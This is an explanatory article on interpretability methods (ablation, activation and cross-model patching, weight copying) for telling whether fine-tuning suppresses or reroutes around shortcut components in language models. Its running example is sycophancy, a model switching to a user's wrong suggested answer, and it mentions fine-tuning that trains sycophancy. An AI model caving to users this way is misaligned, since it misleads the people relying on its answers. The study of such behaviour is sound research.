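# Does fine-tuning suppress shortcut-carrying components in language models or reroute computation around them?

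## What is a shortcut inside a language model, and what could fine-tuning do to it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, so that it follows instructions, prefers some kinds of answer to others, or gets better at problems with checkable solutions. At any stage, a model can reach right answers by using a shortcut, which is a cue that correlates with the right answer but isn't the reason for it. Fine-tuning can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but the change in its answers doesn't show what changed inside the network. Fine-tuning may have suppressed the parts that carry the shortcut, or those parts may work as before while the answer now depends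 on something else.

Suppose a model correctly answers C to a four-option question. A user asks the same question but adds "I think the answer is B", and the model now picks B, although the user gives no evidence for B. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) calls this switch caving and treats it as a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A stated opinion presumably works as a cue because people who name an answer are right more often than chance, but the cue fails when the user is wrong.

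*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance when the layout changed. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would have classified every training picture correctly, so testing on similar pictures can't show which of these rules a network uses. For language, the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists shortcuts based on negation words (taken as a sign that one sentence contradicts another), word overlap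 between two sentences, the usual position of the answer in a passage, and writing style.

To expose a shortcut, a test needs conflict items, which are questions where the shortcut points to the wrong answer, like the question with the mistaken user. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) show in *Deneb-Vritra* how much an ordinary test can hide. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that scores answer options instead of writing text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, and the description states the rule that should decide the answer. In ordinary questions, the name and description agree. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Laya on plain questions and another on the same questions plus copies with altered names. The two versions scored about the same on 951 ordinary questions, at 86.4% and 87.5%. The researchers then moved every name onto another option's description.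 The version trained only on plain questions followed the misplaced name on 58.8% of these conflict items, compared with 10.9% for the version also trained on altered names.

### How a component pushes towards an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

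A layer normally contains two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head at the last token can pick out the "B" in the user's remark and copy something about it forward. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) consists of many simple units, or neurons, and works on each token separately. If x is the stream entering layer l, a the summed output of the layer's heads and m the output of its MLP block, then

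xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Layers, attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce one behaviour.

After the last layer the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each possible next token. The results are the logits, raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. In the example, the margin is the logit of C minus the logit of B, and the model prefers C when the margin is positive. Because the stream is a sum, the margin is also (apart from a rescaling step) a sum of contributions from the components. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, score a component with output z by

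push(z) = z · (u_C − u_B)

where u_C and u_B are the stored vectors for the two answers. A positive value means that the component pushes directly towards C.

A component can also affect the output indirectly. One head may write "the user named B" into the stream, and a later head may read that information and raise the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. So a shortcut signal can remain in the stream even when no later component uses it any more.

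### Was the shortcut there before fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can suppress only what the starting model already contains. The starting model is the checkpoint where a fine-tuning run begins, which may be a base model or one already fine-tuned several times. Some shortcuts date from pretraining, since most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested follow misleading cues in plain text. The released version of Laya followed the misplaced name on 52.7% of conflict items, so it also had its shortcut before the two fine-tuning runs. The drop to 10.9% therefore counts as removing an existing shortcut, at least in behaviour.

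Fine-tuning can also create shortcuts. According to *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026), instruction-tuned models often gain accuracy in further fine-tuning by exploiting spurious correlations. Eshuijs and colleagues planted such a correlation while fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews. They put one arbitrarily chosen actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the name associated with negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%. Inserting the other name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model would show the shortcut growing, so testing for suppression requires a later round of training that works against the shortcut.

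A shortcut can come partly from pretraining and partly from fine-tuning. For example, a base model may recognise negation words without treating them as a sign that a reviewer disliked a film. Fine-tuning on reviews where these words usually accompany a bad opinion can then teach the model to use this existing ability to predict the label. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, call an ability of this sort "weakly relevant" to the task.

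### Three kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with finished responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is the same as in pretraining. It is high when the model gives a low probability to the next token of the response, and prompt tokens do not count towards it. Each update makes the given response more likely, and whether this works against a shortcut depends on the examples. If the cue always agrees with the response, following the cue lowers the loss just as well as solving the question. Khan and colleagues also trained on labelled examples. When they added copies of questions with neutral strings in place of names, name-following was still 51.6%. Adding conflict items, which are copies with the names moved onto other descriptions, reduced it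 to 6.8%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It compares the model's probabilities p with the probabilities p₀ of a frozen reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log p(chosen)/p₀(chosen) − log p(rejected)/p₀(rejected) ] )

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the reference model. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, and it falls when that gap widens relative to the reference. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often go down, with the rejected one falling further. Training on a pair works against the shortcut if the rejected response agrees with the mistaken user, and in favour of it if the chosen response does.

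Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs prompts and a way to check answers, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. The model samples several answers to each prompt, the checker typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the update makes the correct samples more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name as the stage after SFT and DPO. A prompt that the model always solves, or never solves, gives no training signal, because all its samples earn the same reward. The model can therefore learn from a conflict item only if some of its samples don't follow the cue.

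### The possible outcomes

All three methods compute their loss or reward from the model's outputs. None of them specifies which component should change, so several different internal changes can produce the same outputs.

The mistaken user makes the differences easy to see in a deliberately simple model. Suppose one head writes "the user named B" into the stream with strength s. Later components turn each unit of that signal into a push of size g towards B. Everything else, above all the model's knowledge of the subject, pushes towards C with strength k. Then

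margin = k − g × s

With k = 3, g = 1 and s = 5, the margin is −2 and the model answers B. Without the user's remark, s is 0, so the margin is 3 and the model answers C.

Deletion means that the head can no longer compute the signal, so s is 0 whatever the user writes. Under suppression the head can still compute it but writes it more weakly. Rerouting leaves the writing of the signal as it was and makes the answer depend on other pathways, which can happen in two ways. Later components may disregard the signal, so that g shrinks. They might stop reading it, or one of them might cancel it; Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that clear information from the stream by writing its negative. Alternatively, a competing pathway grows stronger and k rises until it outweighs the shortcut. (Jain and colleagues drew up a related list for capabilities in general: a minimal transformation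 of the old capability, its deletion, or the amplification of another one.)

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The last column shows results for an unfamiliar question, where the push towards the right answer is only 1.5 in every case.

| Outcome | Signal written (s) | Push per unit of signal (g) | Push towards C (k) | Margin | Margin, unfamiliar question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
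| Starting model | 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Deletion | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Suppression | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rerouting: signal disregarded | 5 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rerouting: competing pathway strengthened | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | −3.5 |

All four outcomes give C on the familiar question, so even a test made up of conflict items would score them the same. The unfamiliar question distinguishes the strengthened competitor from the other three, because the old shortcut is still at full strength and determines the answer again. Suppression and disregard give the same answers in both columns, and no choice of k would separate them, because the margin depends only on the product of g and s. Telling them apart requires measuring or changing something inside the network.

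Khan and colleagues did this with the version of Laya trained on altered names, blocking the connections through which each option's description affects that option's score in layers 14 to 17 of 28. On a sample of 320 conflict items, the model followed the name 55.9% of the time with the block, up from 11.2% without it. The released model followed the name 63.4% of the time under the same block, so the name pathway seems to have kept most of its strength while the description pathway came to outweigh it. This is a clear example of training strengthening a competing pathway, though it comes from synthetic questions and a single, rather unusual architecture.

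How the shortcut can come back depends on what fine-tuning did to it. If fine-tuning deleted the shortcut, the model would have to learn it again from data. If fine-tuning weakened the shortcut's signal, further training would only have to strengthen it, and if the rest of the model stopped using the signal, further training would only have to restore that use. If fine-tuning instead strengthened a competing mechanism, the shortcut could return without further training on questions where that mechanism is weak. In a second pair of Laya models, the researchers left two of four sets of options out of fine-tuning. The model that had seen altered names followed the misplaced name on 9.2% of items from the sets used in fine-tuning and on 27.3% of items from the new sets. A competing mechanism that is weaker on unfamiliar material would produce this pattern, but so would any other fix that only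 partly transfers.

A lost behaviour can also become harder to recover as training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, though with grammar rules and whole languages, not shortcuts. They pretrained a small transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French nearly vanished from its output well before the hundredth training step, but its internal representation of French began to decay only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text was reintroduced before this decay, but relearned it much less well afterwards. They also ran experiments with an artificial grammar, and traced the slow loss to noise from the updates, which kept accumulating long after the output had settled. If shortcuts behave the same way, a long fine-tuning run could first suppress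 or reroute around a shortcut and later delete it, without any further change in the model's answers.

These outcomes can also occur together. A shortcut may run through several heads, and training may silence one, leave another unchanged, and improve the knowledge that competes with them. In the simple model, k = 4, g = 0.8 and s = 2.5 again give a margin of 2, four points higher than in the starting model. One of those points comes from the stronger competitor. The other three come from the weaker shortcut, which the head now writes at half strength and later components read a little less.

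## How can ablation and patching tell suppression from rerouting?

Ablation and patching each replace only one part of a running network's computation, such as the output of one attention head, and measure how much the answer changes. What they can reveal therefore depends on which part they replace.

A smaller version of the mistaken-user example puts this into numbers. One attention head, the shortcut head, again writes "the user named B" with strength s, and each unit normally becomes one unit of push towards B. The push towards the right answer, C, is now called the core evidence, c. On a conflict item

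margin = c − s

The starting model has c = 1 and s = 2, which gives a margin of −1 and the wrong answer. Four fine-tuned versions all answer correctly, for different reasons:

- Under suppression the head writes only s = 0.5, and the margin is 0.5.
- Under strengthening the core evidence rises to c = 3 while s stays at 2, and the margin is 1.
- Under disregard the head still writes s = 2, but later components read it at a quarter of the former strength. The push towards B is 0.5, and so is the margin.
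- Under deletion s is 0, and the margin is 1.

Strengthening and disregard are the two kinds of rerouting.

### Removing a component's output

An ablation replaces a component's output z(x) on a prompt x with a value that lacks the information of interest. The prompt and all the weights stay the same, and later components work with the replacement. Researchers mostly use one of three values:

- zero ablation: z(x) → 0
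- mean ablation: z(x) → the average of z(x′) over a reference set of prompts x′
- resample ablation: z(x) → z(x′) for one other prompt x′

If the margin changes, the answer depended on the component's output. A rise in the margin on a conflict item means the component was pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

Zero ablation removes everything the component writes, including any constant part that later components may rely on for every prompt. Zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because nothing makes it a neutral value for the network. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to the prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. The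 result depends on the reference set. If half of the reference prompts contain a remark naming B, the shortcut head's average signal is 1, and mean ablation moves the starting model's margin only from −1 to 0. If none did, the margin would rise to 1.

Researchers use the term resample ablation for two ways of choosing the prompt that supplies the replacement activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* draws that prompt at random. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a matched prompt that differs from the original in one chosen respect. A matched prompt suits shortcuts better because it can differ only in the cue, as when the same question appears without the user's remark.

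In the example, both zero ablation and a matched prompt set s to 0, which raises the starting model's margin by 2. In the fine-tuned versions, the margin rises by 0.5 under suppression, 2 under strengthening, 0.5 under disregard and 0 under deletion. So ablation correctly shows that strengthening left the shortcut's effect unchanged, but it can't distinguish suppression from disregard, because the shortcut favours B by the same amount in both.

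Researchers can also ablate the competing pathway instead of the shortcut, as Khan and colleagues did when they blocked the pathway for option descriptions in Laya. In the example, removing the two extra units of core evidence from the strengthened version returns its margin to −1.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Ablating the shortcut head corrects the starting model's answer, raising accuracy on this item from 0 to 1. It doesn't change accuracy in the four fine-tuned versions, because all four already answer correctly. The loss of this accuracy gain can't show that fine-tuning suppressed the head, because the gain also disappears under strengthening, where the head still pushes toward the wrong answer as hard as before, and under disregard, where its output is as strong as before.

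Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem. Ablation corrects an answer only if the core evidence favors the right answer by less than the shortcut's push, s, against it. Suppose that the core evidence is spread evenly between −1 and 4 across a set of conflict items. With s = 2, the starting model gets 40% right, and ablation raises this to 80%, a gain of 40 points. Fine-tuning that cuts s to 0.5 raises accuracy to 70%, and ablation then adds only 10 points. Fine-tuning that leaves s at 2 and adds 2.5 to the core evidence of every item raises accuracy to 90%, and ablation again adds 10 points. The gain from ablation falls from 40 points to 10 in both cases, even though only the first fine-tuning weakened the shortcut.

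The margin avoids this because components add their outputs to the stream. It measures the logit difference, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it, whatever the other components contribute. A component's effect on a probability depends on those other contributions. If B and C are the only options, ablating the shortcut head raises the probability of C from 27% to 73% in the starting model, but only from 73% to 95% in the strengthened version. The shortcut's push is 2 in both cases, yet the probabilities make it look about half as important after fine-tuning.

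Measuring probabilities can also miss components that work against the right answer, as shortcut components do on conflict items. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that are involved in completing sentences with the right name. Earlier work had identified two heads that push against the right name. When Zhang and Nanda created the altered prompts by swapping names, they found one of these heads using probabilities and both using logit differences. The task involves a grammatical skill rather than a shortcut, but the arithmetic behind the problem is the same.

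A rising margin can also result from general damage to the model. If a model strongly favours the wrong answer, any damage that makes it less confident about everything will bring the two logits closer together. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. *Test, then Route* (2026), which examines how models follow conditional rules, counts an answer as changed only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

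### Patching within one model

Activation patching replaces a component's output with one the network produced in another run. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. The clean run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the component's output. The corrupted run, on "The Colosseum is in", serves as the baseline. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt with the stored output in place. If patching moves the prediction towards "Paris", the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The weights and everything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city, stay the same throughout.

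For the mistaken user, the two prompts are the question with the remark and the question without it:

z(with remark) → z(without remark)

In the starting model, this patch raises the margin from −1 to 1. The opposite patch, from the prompt with the remark into the one without it, lowers the margin from 1 to −1. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a behaviour shows that the patched output is sufficient to bring it back, while breaking a behaviour shows that the original output is necessary to maintain it. If a behaviour requires two components, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and breaking one has no effect.

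Removing the cue signal this way within a single fine-tuned version gives the same four numbers as ablation (0.5, 2, 0.5 and 0). It still can't distinguish suppression from disregard, because the same model both writes and reads the signal. Separating them requires combining the head's output from one model with the later components of the other.

### Patching between a model and its fine-tuned version

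In cross-model patching, both models process the same prompt, and the experimenter copies the output of a component from one model, the donor, into the same place in the other, the recipient:

z_recipient(x) → z_donor(x)

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this technique to study how models keep track of objects. The donor's output replaces the recipient's, while the prompt and the recipient's weights stay the same. If the recipient starts to behave like the donor, that output is enough to transfer the difference in behavior.

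Copying the fine-tuned head's output into the starting model gives a margin of 1 − s, where s is the signal the fine-tuned head writes. The margin is +0.5 under suppression and +1 under deletion. Under strengthening and disregard it stays at −1, because the fine-tuned head still writes the full signal and the starting model still reads all of it. Copying the starting model's signal of 2 into the fine-tuned model brings back the wrong answer under suppression and deletion, and changes nothing under strengthening and disregard.

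| Model | Margin | Rise in margin when the head is ablated | Effect of ablation on accuracy | Margin of the starting model with the fine-tuned output | Margin of the fine-tuned model with the starting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1 | 2 | wrong → right | | |
| Suppression | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | +0.5 | −1 |
| Strengthening | 1 | 2 | none | −1 | +1 |
| Disregard | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | −1 | +0.5 |
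| Deletion | 1 | 0 | none | +1 | −1 |

Patching between the models distinguishes suppression from disregard, which ablation could not do. Patching the head leaves the recipient model's margin unchanged under both strengthening and disregard, so ablation is needed to tell those two apart. Together, the margins from both tests distinguish all four outcomes.

Studies often report the effect of a swap as a fraction of the difference between the two models. If m is the margin or another measure of behaviour,

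F = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

F is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it brings the recipient to the donor's level. Zhang and Nanda use the same calculation for two prompts in one model. In the example, F in both directions is 1 for suppression and deletion, and 0 for strengthening and disregard. F shows whether the change in behaviour lies in the head's output, but not how much of the signal is left, so a study that reports only F leaves out the numbers that distinguish suppression from deletion.

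F can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) reports some effects as such shares and notes that a share above 100% or below 0% means the patched model falls outside the range of the two originals. This happens when fine-tuning makes changes that partly cancel. If fine-tuning deleted the shortcut but also reduced the core evidence to 0.5, the fine-tuned margin would be 0.5. Copying the head's output into the starting model would give a margin of 1, which is 133% of the difference. F becomes unstable when the two models behave almost alike, because the denominator is then close to zero.

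### When fine-tuning changes several things at once

When fine-tuning mixes these outcomes, patching in the two directions can give different results. In the mixed case described earlier, the margin rose by 4 points, while the written signal fell from 5 to 2.5 and the reading strength from 1 to 0.8. Copying the fine-tuned signal into the starting model raises the margin by 2.5 points, or 62.5% of the difference. Copying the starting signal into the fine-tuned model lowers the margin by 2 points, or 50%, because later components in that model read the signal less strongly. Suppression has no single correct share here, so a study should report both figures.

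Loos and Eberle (2026) combine the two directions in *KV-Cache Patching*. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 12 narrow tasks. Most tasks trained response habits or skills, and one trained sycophancy about geography. They then swapped the KV cache, which stores information about earlier tokens that attention heads use when the model produces later ones. For each task, they tested whether the fine-tuned cache was sufficient to produce the behaviour in the starting model, and whether the fine-tuned model relied on it. Both were true for the habit of always answering in German. Neither was true for most skills, such as turning text into structured records, so the change there is in the weights the model uses while it generates the answer. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama appeared with either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights, although the starting model already showed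 some of it. One case of harmful behaviour needed both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights.

The simple model can also produce these last two patterns. If fine-tuning sets c to 2.5 and s to 0.5, either change alone is enough for a right answer. If it sets c to 1.8 and s to 1.2, the answer is right only with both changes. A yes-or-no test puts these two models in opposite categories, even though F is 0.5 in both directions for both. The categories differ because of how far each margin lies from zero, so which parts count as sufficient or necessary can depend on how difficult the test questions are. It can also depend on the training method. Loos and Eberle's main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the response habits moved towards the pattern in which either the cache or the weights alone are enough.

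### Finding where rerouting happens

At the shortcut head, the only sign of rerouting is a failed patch, and a patch can fail for many reasons. Finding a component whose output does carry the difference is stronger evidence. In the strengthened version, copying the outputs that supply the core evidence into the starting model raises its margin from −1 to 1. Under disregard, copying the outputs of the components that read the shortcut signal should raise the margin to 0.5.

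A common search method copies the whole residual stream after one layer and repeats this for every layer. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps hidden states between base and preference-tuned models one layer at a time, and scores the result by how much more probable the preferred response is than the rejected one. A copied stream includes everything earlier layers have written. Suppose the shortcut head is in layer 10 and its readers are in layer 20. Copying the stream after layer 15 from the disregarding version would leave the starting model's margin at −1, because its own readers would still act on the full signal. Copying it after layer 25 would give 0.5. Under suppression, copying the stream after layer 10 would already give 0.5. The depth at which F rises therefore helps distinguish a change in writing from a change in reading.

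Path patching changes a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using it to find out whether a component affects the answer directly or through another component. It could identify which later component has stopped using a shortcut signal.

Laubrock examined both layers and positions in the text. Several base models judged negated statements badly, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", although simple classifiers trained on their internal states could tell true from false almost perfectly. Post-training corrected the models' answers. Laubrock traced this improvement in four models. From the middle layers onwards, it lay in the states at the tokens after the statement, where the model forms its answer. In earlier layers, the states at the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one model. The evidence concerns truth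 judgements rather than shortcuts, and the models began to use a signal they had represented but not used, which is the opposite of disregard. Still, it shows that training can change how a model uses a signal without having to create that signal.

### Copying weights and attention patterns

A head can write a weaker signal because its own weights have changed or because an earlier component now gives it less to work with. Copying its output doesn't distinguish these explanations, since the output already contains the results of all earlier processing in the donor. Copying weights does:

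θ_recipient(component) → θ_donor(component)

Copying one component's weights into the other model, with the prompt and all other weights unchanged, makes the component process that model's own inputs. If the behaviour changes, the copied weights account for at least some of the difference between the models. Suppose the suppressed shortcut head writes 0.5 only because an earlier head has stopped passing on the letter B. Copying the shortcut head's output into the starting model still gives a margin of +0.5, but copying its weights leaves the margin at −1. Copying the earlier head's weights gives +0.5.

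Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compare weight copying with output patching for the skill of following instructions. Like F, their score is the fraction of the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version that swapping a component restores. They measure that difference in an internal state linked to following the instruction instead of in a margin. Weight copying mainly identified components in shallow layers, while output patching identified heads in the middle layers that gather the signal and pass it on. A head that looks decisive when its output is patched may therefore be collecting changes made elsewhere.

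Laubrock found a similar gap using model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. In two models that had become worse at judging whether German texts were AI-written, the weights responsible for the decline were in the early layers, but from mid-depth on, the states that transferred the change were at the tokens after the text.

A weight copy that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the copied component may depend on other changes that the recipient model lacks. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for cue-following heads into aligned models and saw almost no change in caving. They conclude only that these weights don't account for the difference between the models, since the heads still received inputs from the aligned model's other layers. To check that weight copying could work at all, they copied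 early layers from a fine-tuned model into the base model, which raised caving. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* makes the timing of weight copying more precise.

This 2025 paper uses the fine-tuned weights only for chosen components on chosen tokens, and the original weights everywhere else. This shows where in a text the new weights matter.

Swapping attention patterns isolates another part of a head's work. For each token i, a head computes a weight A_ij for every token j up to that point, by comparing a query from token i with a key from token j. It then adds up the contents, or values, v_j of those tokens in proportion to the weights:

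head output at i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

A final set of weights maps this sum into the stream. The swap replaces A with the donor's pattern for the same prompt and keeps the recipient's own values and all of its weights. If behaviour changes, the models differ in how their heads distribute attention, and this difference affects the answer. In the example, the starting model's signal of 2 might come from an attention weight of 0.8 on the letter B times a content of 2.5. If fine-tuning reduced the attention weight to 0.2, the signal would fall to 0.5, and swapping the pattern into the starting model would raise its margin to 0.5. If fine-tuning instead reduced the content to 0.625, the signal would also fall to 0.5, but swapping the pattern would change nothing.

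Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of all heads in six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. They measured how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option it names. For cues in which the user suggests an answer, the swap moved this measure 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions and in two training pipelines. Because almost any disturbance changes behaviour a little, they also tested 20 random sets of six layers per pipeline, avoiding the middle band and the layers with the main cue-following heads. None of these moved the measure by as much as 30%. The attention patterns in the middle layers account for most of the change in this shortcut's strength, though here training had made the shortcut stronger.

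### Full suppression and deletion

In the table, suppression differs from deletion only in that the suppressed head still writes 0.5 on average. Researchers still need to check individual questions, because a head that writes the full signal on a quarter of them and nothing on the rest has the same average.

If suppression were complete, s would be 0 and every entry in its row would match deletion. Ablating the head would change nothing, patching its output into the starting model would bring that model to +1, and patching the starting model's output into the fine-tuned one would bring it to −1. These results depend on what the head writes on the test prompts. They don't show whether it could still compute the signal, which depends on how it would behave after a further change to its weights. Training might have reduced the head's output weights to zero and left its attention to the user's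 letter intact, or it might have erased the attention as well. An intact attention pattern would hint at suppression, but only a relearning test examines the ability itself. This test trains the model briefly on data where the cue works again and measures how fast the shortcut returns.

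## When do these tests give the wrong answer?

Removing the shortcut head changes only the margin in the simple model, but in a real network, later layers also react to the replaced output, sometimes in ways that no ordinary text would cause. Researchers have measured these reactions for skills and factual recall, not for shortcuts. But the resulting errors come from how transformers combine their components' outputs, so they should affect shortcut components too.

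### Damage from the ablation itself

Zero ablation can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* divides the resulting harm into two parts. One is the loss of the information in the component's output. The other, which the paper calls spoofing, occurs when the replacement gives later layers misleading input, because it resembles the output for some other prompt or conflicts with the remaining components' outputs. To separate the two, the researchers searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. Like zero, this constant contains no information about the prompt, so any extra harm from zeroing must come from spoofing.

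One test used indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median head or MLP block, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, so about 89% of the harm from zeroing came from spoofing. The best constant did 33.0% as much harm as the mean, 17.7% as much as an output from a random prompt, and 88.9% as much as an output from a matched prompt with different names, so matched prompts add little harm of their own.

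Zeroing can also make two models look different when they use the shortcut identically. Suppose the shortcut head pushes 5 points towards B when the user names B and 3 points when there is no remark, so the remark adds 2. Fine-tuning then removes the constant 3 and changes nothing else. Zeroing the head raises the margin by 5 before fine-tuning and by 2 afterwards, which looks like suppression. Replacing the head's output with its output on the matched prompt without the remark raises the margin by 2 both times. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the general point that under zero, mean and resample ablation, the data, not the experimenter, determines how far the signal moves.

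The rescaling step before the logits causes another error. The model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length, so if removing a head shortens the vector, every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. This sometimes raised the logit of the correct next token, even though the head itself had been increasing that logit. No other component came after the head, so only the rescaling could have caused the rise.

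The direction of this error depends on the sign of the margin. If removing an irrelevant head enlarges everything else by 10%, a margin of −1 in the starting model becomes −1.1, and a margin of 1 in the fine-tuned model becomes 1.1. The head would then seem to support the right answer in the starting model and oppose it in the fine-tuned one. Holding the scale at its original value during the ablation prevents this error.

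Ablation also removes some of the network's general capacity, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares ablating a task's circuit with ablating the same number of random components of the same type. For most of the six tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm. But ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. With one method of finding circuits, the difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. A test of whether a layer or head carries a shortcut should therefore go beyond random components and check that ablating the layer or head leaves answers to unrelated questions mostly unchanged.

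### Compensation for a missing component

After an ablation, later components may change their outputs and make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported it for indirect object identification, where three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the right name's margin by only 5%, because other heads took over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the same heads, and the margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29. *MURANO* (2026) used mean ablation and found a slight rise, from 3.484 to 3.520.

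These numbers alone understate the role of the three heads, making it look negligible. When Gong and colleagues removed them together with eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. In another test, they removed the three heads and held the backups that their method had found at their original outputs, and the margin fell sharply.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. When they replaced a middle layer's output, later layers recovered about 70% of the drop in the logit of the model's preferred token. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that raised this logit more than before, and the rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the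 logit but now lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If the head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, though the amount varied greatly between prompts.

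A backup may do nothing until the main component is gone. Alternatively, a later component may oppose the main signal all the time, so that removing the signal also removes the opposition. Ahmad and colleagues found constant opposition of this kind in four instruction-tuned models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the strength λ of the signal from the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. At λ = 1 the signal had its original value, at −1 it had the value for the opposite verdict, and at 0 it favoured neither. The contribution of a later unit followed an almost straight line:

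contribution = a + γλ

A unit that switched on only after the signal had disappeared would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that these units opposed the signal.

A small ablation effect is correct when a later component constantly cancels what the shortcut head writes, because that is a form of disregard. A dormant backup, however, causes an error. Take the strengthened version of the mistaken-user model, with core evidence of 3 and a shortcut signal of 2, and add a backup head that writes 1.5 towards B only when the main head is missing. Ablating the main head now raises the margin by 0.5 instead of 2, and copying its output into the starting model still gives −1. Both results match those for disregard. Ablating the main head and the backup together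 raises the margin by the full 2, whereas under disregard, ablating the shortcut head and the component that cancels it would still raise the margin by only 0.5.

Fine-tuning can also change how much a model compensates. Ahmad and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models on statements that both judged correctly. The same units compensated in both, but to different degrees. The table gives the margin these units restored as a share of the margin the intervention destroyed.

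| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |

Suppose that when a shortcut head is ablated, other components compensate for 25% of its effect before fine-tuning but only 10% afterwards. If the head pushes 2 points towards B in both models, ablation would measure an effect of 1.5 points before fine-tuning and 1.8 afterwards, so an unchanged shortcut would seem to have grown stronger. If compensation rose instead, fine-tuning would seem to have suppressed the shortcut.

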